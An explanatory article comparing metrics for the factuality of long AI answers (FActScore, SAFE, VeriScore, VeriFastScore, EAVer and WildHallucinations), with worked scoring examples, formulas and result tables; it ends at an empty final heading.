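# Measuring the factuality of long AI answers beyond biographies: VeriScore, WildHallucinations and later metrics

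## What FActScore measured, and why biographies are a special case

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question with several paragraphs, and some of the statements in them may be false. Long-form factuality is the extent to which the factual statements in an answer of a paragraph or more are true. Researchers estimate it by checking the statements against evidence, such as an encyclopedia article or web search results. The best-known check of this kind is *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which tested short biographies and found that Wikipedia supported only about 58% of the facts in those ChatGPT wrote. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) and WildHallucinations, a benchmark from the same year, extended the idea to other tasks and subjects, and to evidence from the open web.

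A biography is harder to grade than a one-word answer because even a single sentence can be partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 separate pieces of information on average, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported information. If one error fails the whole answer, a biography with one wrong date gets the same grade as one that is entirely invented. Adding a "partly supported" grade doesn't help much, since annotators tend to disagree about what it covers.

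### From a paragraph to a score

Min and colleagues grade atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. They check every fact against a chosen evidence source, here Wikipedia, and report the share that the source supports as the answer's factual precision.

Suppose a user asks a model for a biography of Marta Ellingsen, an invented chemist, and it writes: "Marta Ellingsen, born in 1931, was a Norwegian chemist who taught at the University of Bergen. She won the Lindqvist Medal for her work on sea ice." This text splits into six atomic facts. For each one, the automatic version of FActScore retrieves the five most relevant passages from Ellingsen's Wikipedia article (also invented) and asks a language model whether the fact is true, given those passages.

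| Atomic fact | Content of the article | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Marta Ellingsen was born in 1931. | Gives 1931 | Supported |
| Marta Ellingsen was Norwegian. | Agrees | Supported |
| Marta Ellingsen was a chemist. | Agrees | Supported |
| She taught at the University of Bergen. | Names only the University of Oslo | Unsupported |
| She won the Lindqvist Medal. | Lists the medal | Supported |
| The medal was for her work on sea ice. | Gives no reason for the award | Unsupported |

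Four of the six facts are supported, so the factual precision is 67%. Sentence-by-sentence grading would have given zero, since each sentence contains an unsupported fact. The sea-ice fact may well be true, because "unsupported" covers facts that the evidence doesn't address as well as facts that it contradicts.

In symbols, for an answer $y$ with atomic facts $A_y$ and an evidence source $C$,

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

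and a model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it answers. Abstentions, where the model declines to give facts about the person, drop out of the average. So a model can raise its score by declining the hard cases, or by writing very little: "Marta Ellingsen was a chemist" would earn 100%. Min and colleagues knew this and recommended reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts next to the score. Later metrics add a measure of factual recall, which gives credit for the number of supported claims.

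### The 2023 results

The original study sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, a public database. The sample was spread evenly across four world regions and five levels of fame, measured by mentions in Wikipedia and page views. Three commercial systems received the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, first split each answer into atomic facts. Human annotators corrected the split, and a second group labeled each fact against English Wikipedia. Where two people labeled the same answer, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system.

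| System | Prompts answered | Facts per answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

Annotators could also label a fact "irrelevant" if it depended on an earlier, unsupported fact or had nothing to do with the person. The published scores match the published label shares only if irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, where they count as failures. Excluding them would raise ChatGPT's score to roughly 65% and PerplexityAI's to roughly 85%.

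ChatGPT's accuracy score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. Thin Wikipedia articles could explain some of that fall, so Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's answers about rare people. They found support for three. If the same proportion held across the rarest group, its score would rise only to perhaps 24%. Thirty facts is a small sample, but I don't see how sampling error alone could close the remaining gap.

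Facts late in an answer were also less likely to be correct than facts near the start. The original explanation was that commonly known facts come first and that early errors lead to later ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with the newer GPT-4o in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. Asking for 500 words instead of 100 lowered precision from 94.5% to 90.5%. But planting an error in the first sentence did not make the rest of the biography less accurate (91.2%, against 90.8% without the error). Spreading 400 words over two parts of a person's life gave a precision 2 to 3 points higher than devoting all 400 to one part. These results suggest that precision falls mostly because the model runs out of facts it can reliably produce.

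Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version. They report that it comes within 2 percentage points of the human score. This holds for the best variant for each system, but no single variant came that close for all three. The comparison is also between averages, so an evaluator that wrongly accepts as many facts as it wrongly rejects will match the human score even if it mislabels many individual facts.

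These 2023 scores are for systems of that time, so 58% does not describe current chatbots. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a rerun of the FActScore prompts in which a different grader, OpenAI's o3 model, lists the relevant claims and checks them by browsing the web. With their own browsing disabled, gpt-5-thinking got 3.7% of its biography claims wrong and o3 got 24.2% wrong, according to OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2023 ones because the grader and evidence source changed. They are also error rates, so lower is better, whereas higher was better for the 2023 scores. The FActScore result that VentureBeat reported for xAI's Grok 4.1, 2.97%, was also an error rate, so its drop from 9.89% was an improvement.

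### What makes biographies easy to score

FActScore's definition assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because together they come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. This is mostly due to four features of the task, and each leaves open a question about other kinds of answer.

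A biography has one named subject, so the checker can look up the right article and interpret "She won the Lindqvist Medal" even though the sentence doesn't name her. Shared names can still cause errors. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that combines facts about different people called Dick Hanley. Wikipedia supports each fact separately, so the misleading paragraph scores 100%. Researchers can also measure how well known a biography's subject is, which made it possible to find that accuracy falls for rarer subjects. It remains unclear whether accuracy falls in the same way for obscure places, products or ideas, and how to define rarity for a question that has no single subject.

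Each biography is also checked against a single reference article, which a system with search could copy. PerplexityAI could in principle have scored 100% this way, but it scored 71.5%, and its precision still fell by half as people became rarer. Search therefore helped less than one might expect, even where a single page held most of the answers. It may help even less where no such page exists. In the GPT-5 figures, turning browsing on cut o3's error rate from 24.2% to 5.7% on biographies, but only from 5.9% to 4.5% on questions about broad concepts, according to OpenAI's companion chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

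Relying on one article can also miss claims that other sources support. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked biography claims against both the subject's Wikipedia article and web search results. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported. That is much less reassuring than three facts in thirty, although the two studies used different models and claim-extraction methods.

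The facts in a biography are short and densely packed. Song and colleagues counted about 2.1 checkable claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies, against 0.9 in its answers to ordinary chatbot requests and almost none in its fiction. Answers to history questions were nearly as dense, at 1.9, so biographies stand out more for how short their facts are. FActScore's atomic facts averaged 7 words, while claims from answers to "explain like I'm five" questions averaged 12. Some of that gap comes from the extraction method, but some claims are also hard to split. For example, splitting the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct would lose the part about the precedent, which is the main point.

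This makes it hard to know whether an accuracy such as 58% on biographies is typical of long answers or unusually low. Biographies require many exact dates, places and titles, and a model may do better when it has to explain something. Amatya and colleagues measured one small model's precision at 0.35 on biographies and 0.62 on general fact-seeking instructions.

Finally, biographies contain little opinion. Nearly every sentence makes a checkable claim, so a method that extracts everything rarely extracts something it shouldn't. An ordinary chatbot answer also contains advice, analogies and hypothetical examples, which FActScore would break into "facts" and mark unsupported. A model that used more analogies would score lower even if its factual claims were just as accurate, which could change how models rank. In a larger automatic evaluation covering 500 more people, Min and colleagues found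 that GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored well above the open models of the time, and that bigger models scored above smaller ones in the same family. Two versions of the automatic scorer gave closely matching scores (a correlation of 0.99), but both scored only biographies, so these results don't show whether the same models would rank highest on other kinds of answers.

The original study included one small test outside biographies. Its researchers asked ChatGPT to summarize ten papers on language processing and checked the summaries against an archive of such papers. The automatic score was 73.6% and the human score 66.2%, a gap about as large as some of those on biographies. This is mild evidence that the procedure can run on other material, but ten prompts to one model provide no evidence about rankings, rarity or search.

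### SAFE and LongFact

Jerry Wei and colleagues made the first large extension in 2024, with a set of questions called LongFact and a checker called SAFE. LongFact has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, according to *Beyond Precision* (2026). GPT-4 wrote the prompts, which ask for detail about either specific objects, such as a person or a place, or broad concepts.

SAFE replaces the Wikipedia article with Google Search, which requires extra steps. A search for a claim about "she" wouldn't identify the person, so after splitting the answer into claims, SAFE has a language model rewrite each one to stand alone: "She won the Lindqvist Medal" becomes "Marta Ellingsen won the Lindqvist Medal." It then discards claims that aren't relevant to the question. For each remaining claim, SAFE writes search queries, five by default, and judges the claim against the results. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE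 took nearly 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer without running steps in parallel, compared with 40 seconds and $0.02 for FActScore.

Song and colleagues examined SAFE closely and were not convinced that it had moved beyond biographies. Its prompt for splitting answers into claims was FActScore's biography prompt with a short task description added. It still extracted everything, including subjective remarks and trivia such as "3.2 is a number."

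Song and colleagues also objected to SAFE's relevance step. Running SAFE's extraction on five texts produced 211 claims, of which the step removed 11%. Of the removed claims, 58% were relevant, such as the construction date of an Italian castle in an answer about beautiful castles. The other removed items were tautologies or not claims at all. By my arithmetic, that is about 13 relevant claims lost from five texts, so the percentages are shaky, but it's a bad sign that most of the removals were mistakes. Whether a metric needs such a filter is a separate question. Song and colleagues saw no answers stray from the question in the way the step is meant to catch, but Amatya and colleagues later found supported but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers from a small model and its retrained variants.

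The most important objection to generalization is that Wei and colleagues tested SAFE's accuracy only on FActScore's biography data, although they ran it on answers to LongFact's object prompts. Even those prompts are partly biographical, since six of the 38 topics consist mostly of "Who is" questions. Zhao and colleagues have since compared both checkers with human annotators who could search the whole internet. SAFE agreed with the annotators on 84% of facts and FActScore on 70%, but those 786 facts also came from biographies.

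## How VeriScore extracts, checks and scores claims

Like SAFE, VeriScore extracts claims from an answer, searches the web and verifies the claims. The biggest change from SAFE is that VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims.

### Extraction

Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a statement of one event or state, including any details of time, place or identity needed to make clear what it refers to. "Jensen Huang founded Nvidia in California in 1993" describes an event, and "Westborough is a town in Massachusetts" describes a state. Because VeriScore keeps these details in the claim, a wrong year makes the whole Nvidia claim unsupported. FActScore would probably split that sentence into separate facts about the founder, the place and the year, and only one of the three would be unsupported. The two metrics can therefore give different precisions for the same answer.

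In practice, "one state" is loosely defined. One worked example in the extraction prompt splits a sentence about the large, starchy, sweet-tasting, tuberous roots of the sweet potato into five claims, one for each adjective and one about the roots' use as a vegetable. Song and colleagues call their definition a working one, and they couldn't settle whether the claim that a 1968 karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation describes a single state or an event and two states.

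A language model extracts claims one sentence at a time. It receives each sentence between two markers, in a sliding window with up to three earlier sentences and at most one later sentence. If the text answers a question, VeriScore puts the question before the window. If there is no question and the paragraph is longer than five sentences, it puts the paragraph's first sentence there instead. The model takes claims only from the marked sentence and uses the rest of the window to replace pronouns and vague phrases with names. This replaces SAFE's separate rewriting step.

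Suppose the invented biography of Marta Ellingsen ended like this: "She won the Lindqvist Medal for her work on sea ice. Her notebooks are a treasure chest, and every student of the Arctic should read them." FActScore had two facts from the first sentence, but VeriScore would plausibly extract a single claim, "Marta Ellingsen won the Lindqvist Medal for her work on sea ice". If no source gives the reason for the award, that claim is unsupported, and the biography gets no credit even for the medal. The second sentence contains only opinion and advice, so the model should return the fixed reply "No verifiable claim."

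The prompt also excludes hypotheticals, instructions, fiction and personal stories. If only part of a sentence can be checked, the model should extract that part. In another of the prompt's examples, a writer quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett and then speculates about how the sport's history might have gone differently. The sample answer contains only the claim that Garnett said those words.

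VeriScore has no relevance filter like SAFE's, so supported claims count toward the score even when they are irrelevant or repeat one another, as Amatya and colleagues point out.

### Search and verification

VeriScore uses each claim, word for word, as a Google query. It sends the query through Serper, a commercial service that delivers Google results to programs, and collects the title, snippet and link of up to ten results. It never opens the pages, so it can miss evidence that appears on a page but not in the snippet.

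A second language model then compares the claim with these results. Its prompt includes the links so that the model can take into account whether a site is trustworthy. Formally, a claim $c$ consists of parts $p$ (in the Nvidia example, the founding, the place and the year), and $E_c$ is the list of search results for that claim. The claim is supported if

$$\forall p \in c:\ \big(\exists e \in E_c:\ e \text{ supports } p\big)\ \wedge\ \neg\big(\exists e \in E_c:\ e \text{ contradicts } p\big)$$

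In words, every part needs at least one result in its favor and none against it. Different results may support different parts.

Song and colleagues started with two further labels. A claim was "contradicted" if some part had evidence against it and none for it. It was "inconclusive" if some part had no evidence either way, or had evidence on both sides. Their annotators found outright contradictions in only 9 of 320 claims, so VeriScore merges both labels into "unsupported". The snippets usually neither confirm nor refute an unsupported claim, so the share of unsupported claims is not an error rate. Separating false claims from unconfirmed ones requires keeping the two labels apart, as *Beyond Precision* does with claims it extracts using VeriScore's procedure.

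Researchers can also merge the labels after the model has answered. GPT-4o matched the human labels best when it chose among three labels that were then merged (an F1 of 0.841, against 0.813 with two labels). The other three models that Song and colleagues tried did slightly better with two, so both options are worth testing on whichever model does the checking.

### The score

Let $C$ be the set of claims extracted from an answer $r$, and let $S(r)$ be the number of those claims that are supported. Factual precision, factual recall and their harmonic mean are

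$$P(r) = \frac{S(r)}{|C|}, \qquad R_K(r) = \min\left(\frac{S(r)}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K(r) = \frac{2\,P(r)\,R_K(r)}{P(r)+R_K(r)}$$

with $F_1@K(r) = 0$ when no claim is supported. A model's VeriScore in a domain, such as biographies or history questions, is the average of $F_1@K$ over the prompts in that domain. Refusals stay in this average and score zero, whereas FActScore drops them.

The June 2024 version of the paper has a mistake that affects anyone who implements the metric from it. Song and colleagues call $S(r)$ the number of supported claims, but their formula for it also divides by $|C|$, so precision would divide by the number of claims twice. The published version treats $S(r)$ as a plain count, as does *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

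$K$ is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. Song and colleagues set it for each domain to the median number of claims extracted per answer across all the models they tested. Its value therefore depends on the extractor and the models tested.

Take an answer with 18 claims, of which 12 are supported, in a domain where $K$ is 21:

$$P = \frac{12}{18} = 0.667, \qquad R_{21} = \frac{12}{21} = 0.571, \qquad F_1@21 = 0.615$$

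When $S(r) \le K$, the formula simplifies to $2S(r)/(|C|+K)$, which is useful for checking code. This gives $24/39$ here, but the same answer would score 0.034 with the stray division left in.

If the answer also contains six sentences of analogy and advice, and the extractor turns each into a claim that no search result confirms, precision drops to $12/24 = 0.5$ and $F_1@21$ to 0.533. VeriScore extracts claims selectively to avoid this penalty.

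### Does the extractor pick the right sentences?

Song and colleagues compared VeriScore's claim extractor with SAFE's on 120 texts, 15 from each of eight sources, ranging from Wikipedia articles and biographies to short stories and posts about personal quarrels. For each text, three annotators saw the two claim lists in random order and chose the one with more verifiable and less unverifiable content, which gave 360 judgements. They chose VeriScore's list about 93% of the time. They preferred SAFE's list in the other 26 judgements, 19 of them only slightly. All three annotators agreed on 99 of the 120 texts (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

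This is good evidence that VeriScore's lists come closer to what its designers wanted. It is weaker evidence of how good the lists are in absolute terms, because SAFE was the only competitor and a preference between two lists can't reveal claims that both extractors missed.

In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) later measured how often extractors miss factual claims. They had three annotators mark which sentences in 396 Microsoft Copilot answers contained a factual claim. They then ran several extractors on the answers, including their own method, Claimify, using the same GPT-4o model for each.

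| Measure | VeriScore | SAFE | Claimify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that follow from the source text | 99.2% | 96.6% | 99.0% |
| Sentences with a factual claim that yielded at least one | 67.8% | 99.5% | 93.9% |
| Sentences without a factual claim that yielded none | 97.9% | 6.5% | 88.3% |

SAFE extracted claims from nearly every sentence, which is consistent with the earlier criticism of it. VeriScore almost never extracted claims from sentences it should have skipped, but it returned nothing for about a third of the sentences that did contain a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson also counted individual pieces of verifiable information, and VeriScore covered only 56% of them. Their test used one dataset and GPT-4o, whereas the original extractor ran on GPT-4, so the exact rates may not carry over. The gap is still large enough to suggest that VeriScore avoids unverifiable content partly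 by skipping claims it should extract.

Claims that the extractor misses change precision only if they are supported more or less often than the claims it finds. The effect on recall is partly offset because $K$ is the median number of claims found by the same extractor, so it falls along with the counts. Recall would be too high if someone combined a more thorough extractor with the published values of $K$.

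Missing context is another source of error. An extractor might turn a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles into the claim that a guest "supports government regulations". If a search found the same guest opposing regulation of another industry, the claim would fail even though the original sentence was true. When Metropolitansky and Larson added the missing context to claims and checked them again, the verdict changed for about 12% of VeriScore's claims. The rates for SAFE and Claimify were nearly the same, so this looks like a general problem with checking claims one by one. Some verdicts may also have changed because a different query returned different search results.

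The number of claims per sentence gives a rough check on whether the extractor separates factual writing from other writing. Song and colleagues calculated it for GPT-4's answers in eight domains, and the table shows their results with the $K$ they used in each.

| Domain | Claims per sentence | $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stories written from a premise (WritingPrompts) | 0.03 | 1 |
| Ordinary chatbot requests (ShareGPT) | 0.92 | 11 |
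| Short factual questions (FreshQA) | 1.00 | 4 |
| "Explain like I'm five" questions (ELI5) | 1.71 | 21 |
| History questions (AskHistorians) | 1.90 | 21 |
| Biographies | 2.08 | 26 |
| LongFact prompts | 2.24 | 32 |
| Continuations of non-fiction books (FreshBooks) | 2.31 | 24 |

The ratios fall in the order one would expect, with stories lowest even though they were the longest texts. The pipeline extracted few claims from GPT-4o's stories, but 71% of those were checkable in principle.

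### Prompted or fine-tuned models

The original version of VeriScore prompts commercial models to extract and verify claims. Scoring 400 GPT-4o answers this way cost Song and colleagues $1,038, or about $2.60 per answer, so for their comparison of 16 models they trained two small open-weight models to imitate the commercial ones. They trained Mistral 7B on GPT-4's claim lists to extract claims, and Llama 3 8B on 13,403 claims labeled by GPT-4o to verify them. Anyone can download and run such models, paying only for hardware and web searches. On a single graphics card, extraction took about four hours for 400 answers, and verification took about two hours for 10,000 claims.

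The small extractor, Mistral, comes close to GPT-4. Their outputs were identical on 44% of 300 test sentences, and two of the researchers judged GPT-4 slightly better on the rest. Mistral sometimes dropped a qualifying word, so that a claim about "summarily laying off workers" became one about laying off workers. It also sometimes combined two claims into one or continued into the next sentence.

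The quality of the small verifier is less certain. Song and colleagues report that it has an F1 of 0.841 against human labels, but the table they cite covers only the prompted commercial and open models, and 0.841 is GPT-4o's score. The Llama model may well be nearly as good, since it learned from GPT-4o.

For a new evaluation, a prompted current model is probably the safer choice if the budget allows. The fine-tuned pair makes sense for large runs or for comparison with the 2024 results. Scores from the two versions shouldn't go in the same table. Even repeated runs of one version can differ. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, fewer than half of the answers had identical claim lists both times. Saving the extracted claims along with the scores lets others see whether a difference between two runs comes from extraction or verification.

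### Faster versions

VeriScore is slow because it handles sentences and claims one at a time. According to *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims requires 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verification calls. These 60 steps take about 100 seconds, which is tolerable for a single benchmark but too slow for training, which may require scoring many thousands of answers.

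VeriFastScore, a replacement for VeriScore, uses each sentence of the answer as a search query before extracting any claims. It pools the resulting snippets (about 186 for a typical answer) and gives them, together with the answer, to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model, which lists the claims and labels each one in a single pass. The model was trained on roughly 9,000 answers that VeriScore had already processed. Prompting alone was not enough, as GPT-4o, given three examples of the task, found no claims in 29% of the answers.

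VeriFastScore's scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 across individual answers and at 0.94 across the average scores of different models. It is therefore a decent substitute for VeriScore when ranking models, but a weaker one when judging a single answer. The two agree even less on individual claims, where VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same label, gave 18% the opposite label and missed 15%.

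These figures measure VeriFastScore's agreement with VeriScore, so they don't reveal errors that the two metrics share. One of the researchers checked 401 of VeriFastScore's claims by hand. About 8.5% of the labels were wrong, and three quarters of those errors were unsupported claims marked as supported.

Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times faster overall than VeriScore. Their average times, 104.4 seconds for VeriScore and 23.0 for VeriFastScore, imply a factor of about 4.5. The larger number may be an average of the speed-ups on individual answers, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. A user planning a large run should use the smaller number to estimate the time it will take.

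A more serious discrepancy is that the VeriFastScore paper defines recall as $\min(|C|/K,\, 1)$, which counts all extracted claims and not only the supported ones. For the answer with 18 claims and 12 supported, this raises recall from 0.571 to 0.857 and the final score from 0.615 to 0.75. The score can also rise when a model adds made-up claims. If an answer has 12 claims, all supported, and $K = 21$, both formulas give it 0.727. Adding four made-up claims lowers the score to 0.649 under VeriScore's formula but raises it to 0.756 under the formula in the VeriFastScore paper. This could be a slip in the write-up, like the one in the VeriScore preprint. Anyone using the metric as a training signal would need to check which version the code implements.

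VeriFastScore still runs a search for every sentence. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes a verifier that searches much less. It groups claims about the same person or topic and assigns each claim a high, medium or low confidence. If every claim in a group has high confidence, it labels them from memory. Otherwise it searches for the group, writes a one-line note on what it found, and uses the note for all the claims in that group. The verifier learned this routine from 1,447 demonstrations that Claude Opus 4.8 produced with access to the correct labels.

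With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, EAVer needed 3.1 searches per answer, compared with 15.6 for VeriFastScore. Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy by macro-F1, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. EAVer scored 2.9 points higher than the best earlier search-based method on VeriFastScore's test set and 4.7 points higher on FaStFact-Bench, a separate set with human labels. Both EAVer and VeriFastScore wrongly accepted a high share of the unsupported claims in VeriFastScore's test set, but VeriFastScore did better on this important measure, at 38% compared with 42% for EAVer.

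In the same comparison, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rerun VeriScore on VeriFastScore's test set, whose labels came from an earlier VeriScore run. The new run reached a macro-F1 of only 63 against those labels and accepted 55% of the claims that the earlier run had marked unsupported. Different models and newer search results presumably account for much of the disagreement, so a VeriScore label depends heavily on which model produced it and when.

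EAVer also changes what "supported" means, because it saves on searches by passing claims in the high-confidence groups without retrieving any evidence. High-confidence claims had an accuracy of 85%, the highest of the three levels. But an error common among language models could go undetected, since the grader may make the same error as the model under test. The lower search cost doesn't seem worth that risk for a published benchmark score, though it may be for screening large numbers of answers.

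## What the scores show outside biographies

Song and colleagues ran the fine-tuned version of VeriScore on answers from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024, with 50 prompts per domain. The table shows factual precision, in percent, for eight of these models. Precision is better than F1@K for comparing domains because F1@K also depends on answer length and on K, which varies by domain.

| Model | Biographies | LongFact | ELI5 | AskHistorians | FreshBooks | ShareGPT |
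|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.5 | 85.4 | 67.1 | 54.2 | 68.8 | 49.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 51.8 | 88.3 | 66.6 | 49.2 | 63.3 | 50.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 47.4 | 86.7 | 69.1 | 52.5 | 60.3 | 50.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 44.2 | 85.8 | 58.9 | 39.6 | 59.6 | 50.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 29.6 | 83.2 | 63.9 | 43.9 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 26.3 | 79.3 | 59.8 | 43.3 | 50.2 | 46.6 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 11.4 | 64.4 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 45.1 | 42.7 |
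| Gemma 2B | 4.3 | 67.2 | 38.6 | 28.2 | 43.1 | 28.8 |

GPT-4o's precision on biographies was far below its precision on LongFact, about the same as on history questions, and slightly higher than on ordinary chatbot requests (ShareGPT). Small models did much worse on biographies than in any other domain. All nine open-weight models had their lowest precision on biographies, but only one of the seven commercial models did. The gap between the best and worst model was 50 points on biographies and between 25 and 31 points in each of the other domains.

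A likely reason is that biographies depend on facts that are rarely repeated. A small model can learn how vaccines work from thousands of web pages, but the birthplace of a minor politician may appear on only a few.

The low ShareGPT scores are harder to interpret, because "unsupported" includes claims that the search snippets don't settle. Song and colleagues examined 40 unsupported claims from GPT-4o's ELI5 answers and book continuations and found no direct evidence against any of them. One claim was that extra locomotives along a long train help spread the pulling force. A search result supported this but called the locomotives "DPUs", and the verifier failed to match the terms. If ordinary chatbot answers contain many claims like this, VeriScore understates their accuracy more than it does for biographies, where dates and job titles are easy to look up.

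### Do rankings carry over?

Song and colleagues concluded that a model's score in one domain doesn't necessarily predict its score in another. They measured agreement between model rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking by biography scores agreed most with the ranking by average score over all six domains (0.83), and the ranking by ShareGPT scores agreed least (0.56).

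Each average includes the domain being compared with it. This inflates the figure for biographies, because their scores vary widely and so strongly influence the average. Leaving each domain out of its own average lowers the figure for biographies to 0.77 and puts ELI5 first at 0.82, while ShareGPT stays at 0.56.

In the published F1@K scores, model rankings on biographies have a Kendall's tau of 0.69 with those on ELI5, but only 0.39 with those on ShareGPT. A tau of 0.39 means that about 70% of model pairs are in the same order on biographies and ShareGPT, where chance would give 50%. With precision instead of F1@K, tau falls to 0.48 for ELI5 and 0.29 for ShareGPT.

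Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Eleven of the 16 models have ShareGPT scores within about six points of each other, and 50 prompts are too few to rank models that close together.

Answer length accounts for some of the reversals too. Qwen1.5 1.8B trails Vicuna 7B on biographies (an F1@K of 14.1 against 23.0) but beats it on ELI5 (57.9 against 51.3), even though Vicuna has higher precision in both domains. Qwen's ELI5 answers averaged 21 sentences to Vicuna's 8, so they contained more supported claims and had higher recall. Qwen's biographies were also about twice as long as Vicuna's, but so few of the extra claims were supported that the length didn't help.

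Length doesn't explain every case. Claude 3 Sonnet's precision on biographies was 15 points higher than the much smaller Mistral 7B v0.2's, but Mistral's was 4 or 5 points higher on ELI5, history questions and ShareGPT. Each of those smaller differences could be chance, although Mistral led on all three. A biography score therefore seems good enough to separate a weak model from a strong one, but a poor guide to which of two similar models will be more accurate on other tasks.

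### WildHallucinations

*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) keeps FActScore's format of one named subject per answer but varies the kind of subject. Its 7,919 names (the paper also says 7,917) come from real conversations between users and chatbots, and include people, places, companies, software and a beer. GPT-3.5 picked out the proper nouns, and GPT-4o checked them and removed names with several meanings, which avoids most of the shared-name problem that affects biographies.

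For each name, WildHallucinations collected up to ten Google results and stored the text of the pages, about six per name on average. It dropped names with no usable page, so the most obscure subjects are missing. Even so, 52% of the remaining names had no Wikipedia page among their sources. Fifteen models then answered the question "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about [entity]?", producing 118,785 answers. FActScore's pipeline split the answers into atomic facts and checked them against the stored pages.

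The table gives precision for five of the models, in percent, in the domains with more than 500 names.

| Model | People | Culture | Geography | Computing | Finance | All names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94.4 | 93.8 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 93.4 |
| GPT-4o | 88.2 | 94.6 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.1 | 92.6 | 92.2 | 91.8 | 89.4 | 88.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.5 | 88.7 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 86.2 | 87.0 |
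| Mistral 7B | 58.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 81.6 | 75.1 |

People were the hardest domain for 13 of the 15 models, and the weaker models again had the largest gaps. Mistral 7B scored 27 points lower on people than on computing, while GPT-4o scored 6 points lower. This agrees well with VeriScore's results, even though the two studies used different prompts, evidence and claim extraction. However, the domain scores don't adjust for rarity, and the people users ask about may be more obscure than the software.

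The drop in accuracy that FActScore found for obscure people also occurs with other kinds of subject. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues estimated a name's rarity from the probability a small language model assigned to it. This is a rough measure, since an obscure company can have a name made of common words. Models without web search were clearly less accurate on rarer names, and the drop was smaller for models with search. In a further comparison, all eight models, including two that could search the web, were less accurate on subjects without a Wikipedia page.

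Turning off search lowered the scores of three of the four search-equipped models but raised the score of the fourth, Perplexity's Sonar-Large. Sonar-Large also scored below Llama 3 70B, the model Perplexity built it on. To find out why search did not help more, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues examined 119 unsupported facts from the search-equipped models Command R and Command R+, both made by Cohere. In 44% of cases, the model retrieved the right text but failed to follow it. Irrelevant search results accounted for only 4%.

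### The strict score and abstention

Precision above 90% partly reflects trivial facts that any model can get right. When FActScore's pipeline split a paragraph about the University of Cambridge into facts, they included "The University of Cambridge is a university" and, a few lines later, "It is a university."

Zhao, Goyal and colleagues therefore added a strict score. An answer gets 1 if every fact in it is supported, and 0 if any fact is unsupported or the model abstains. Trivial facts can't raise this score, since a single error still fails the answer. On the 5,891 names that all of the top five models answered, the two scores look very different:

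| Model | Precision | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.1 | 39.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.7 | 39.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 93.7 | 33.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.4 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.9 | 34.5 |

GPT-4o's answers contained about 27 facts each. If each fact independently had a 95.1% chance of being supported, about 26% of the answers would be free of errors. The actual figure was 39.7%, which means that the errors were concentrated in some of the answers.

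The strict score is biased against longer answers, because they have more chances to fail. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku have the same precision, but GPT-3.5 has the higher strict score. Its answers averaged 22 facts, compared with Haiku's 27. The Sonar models wrote more than 40 facts per answer, so the strict score makes them look worse than their precision does.

Haiku leads the earlier table because it abstained more often. It answered only 73% of the questions, while GPT-4o answered 95%, and the precision score counts only the questions a model answers. On the shared names, GPT-4o's precision rises by nearly 3 points because the harder names are gone. Haiku's barely changes, since it had already declined many of them. Someone who wants a tool that declines to answer when unsure might reasonably prefer Haiku, but it would be wrong to conclude that Haiku knows more than GPT-4o.

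### Why the levels don't compare

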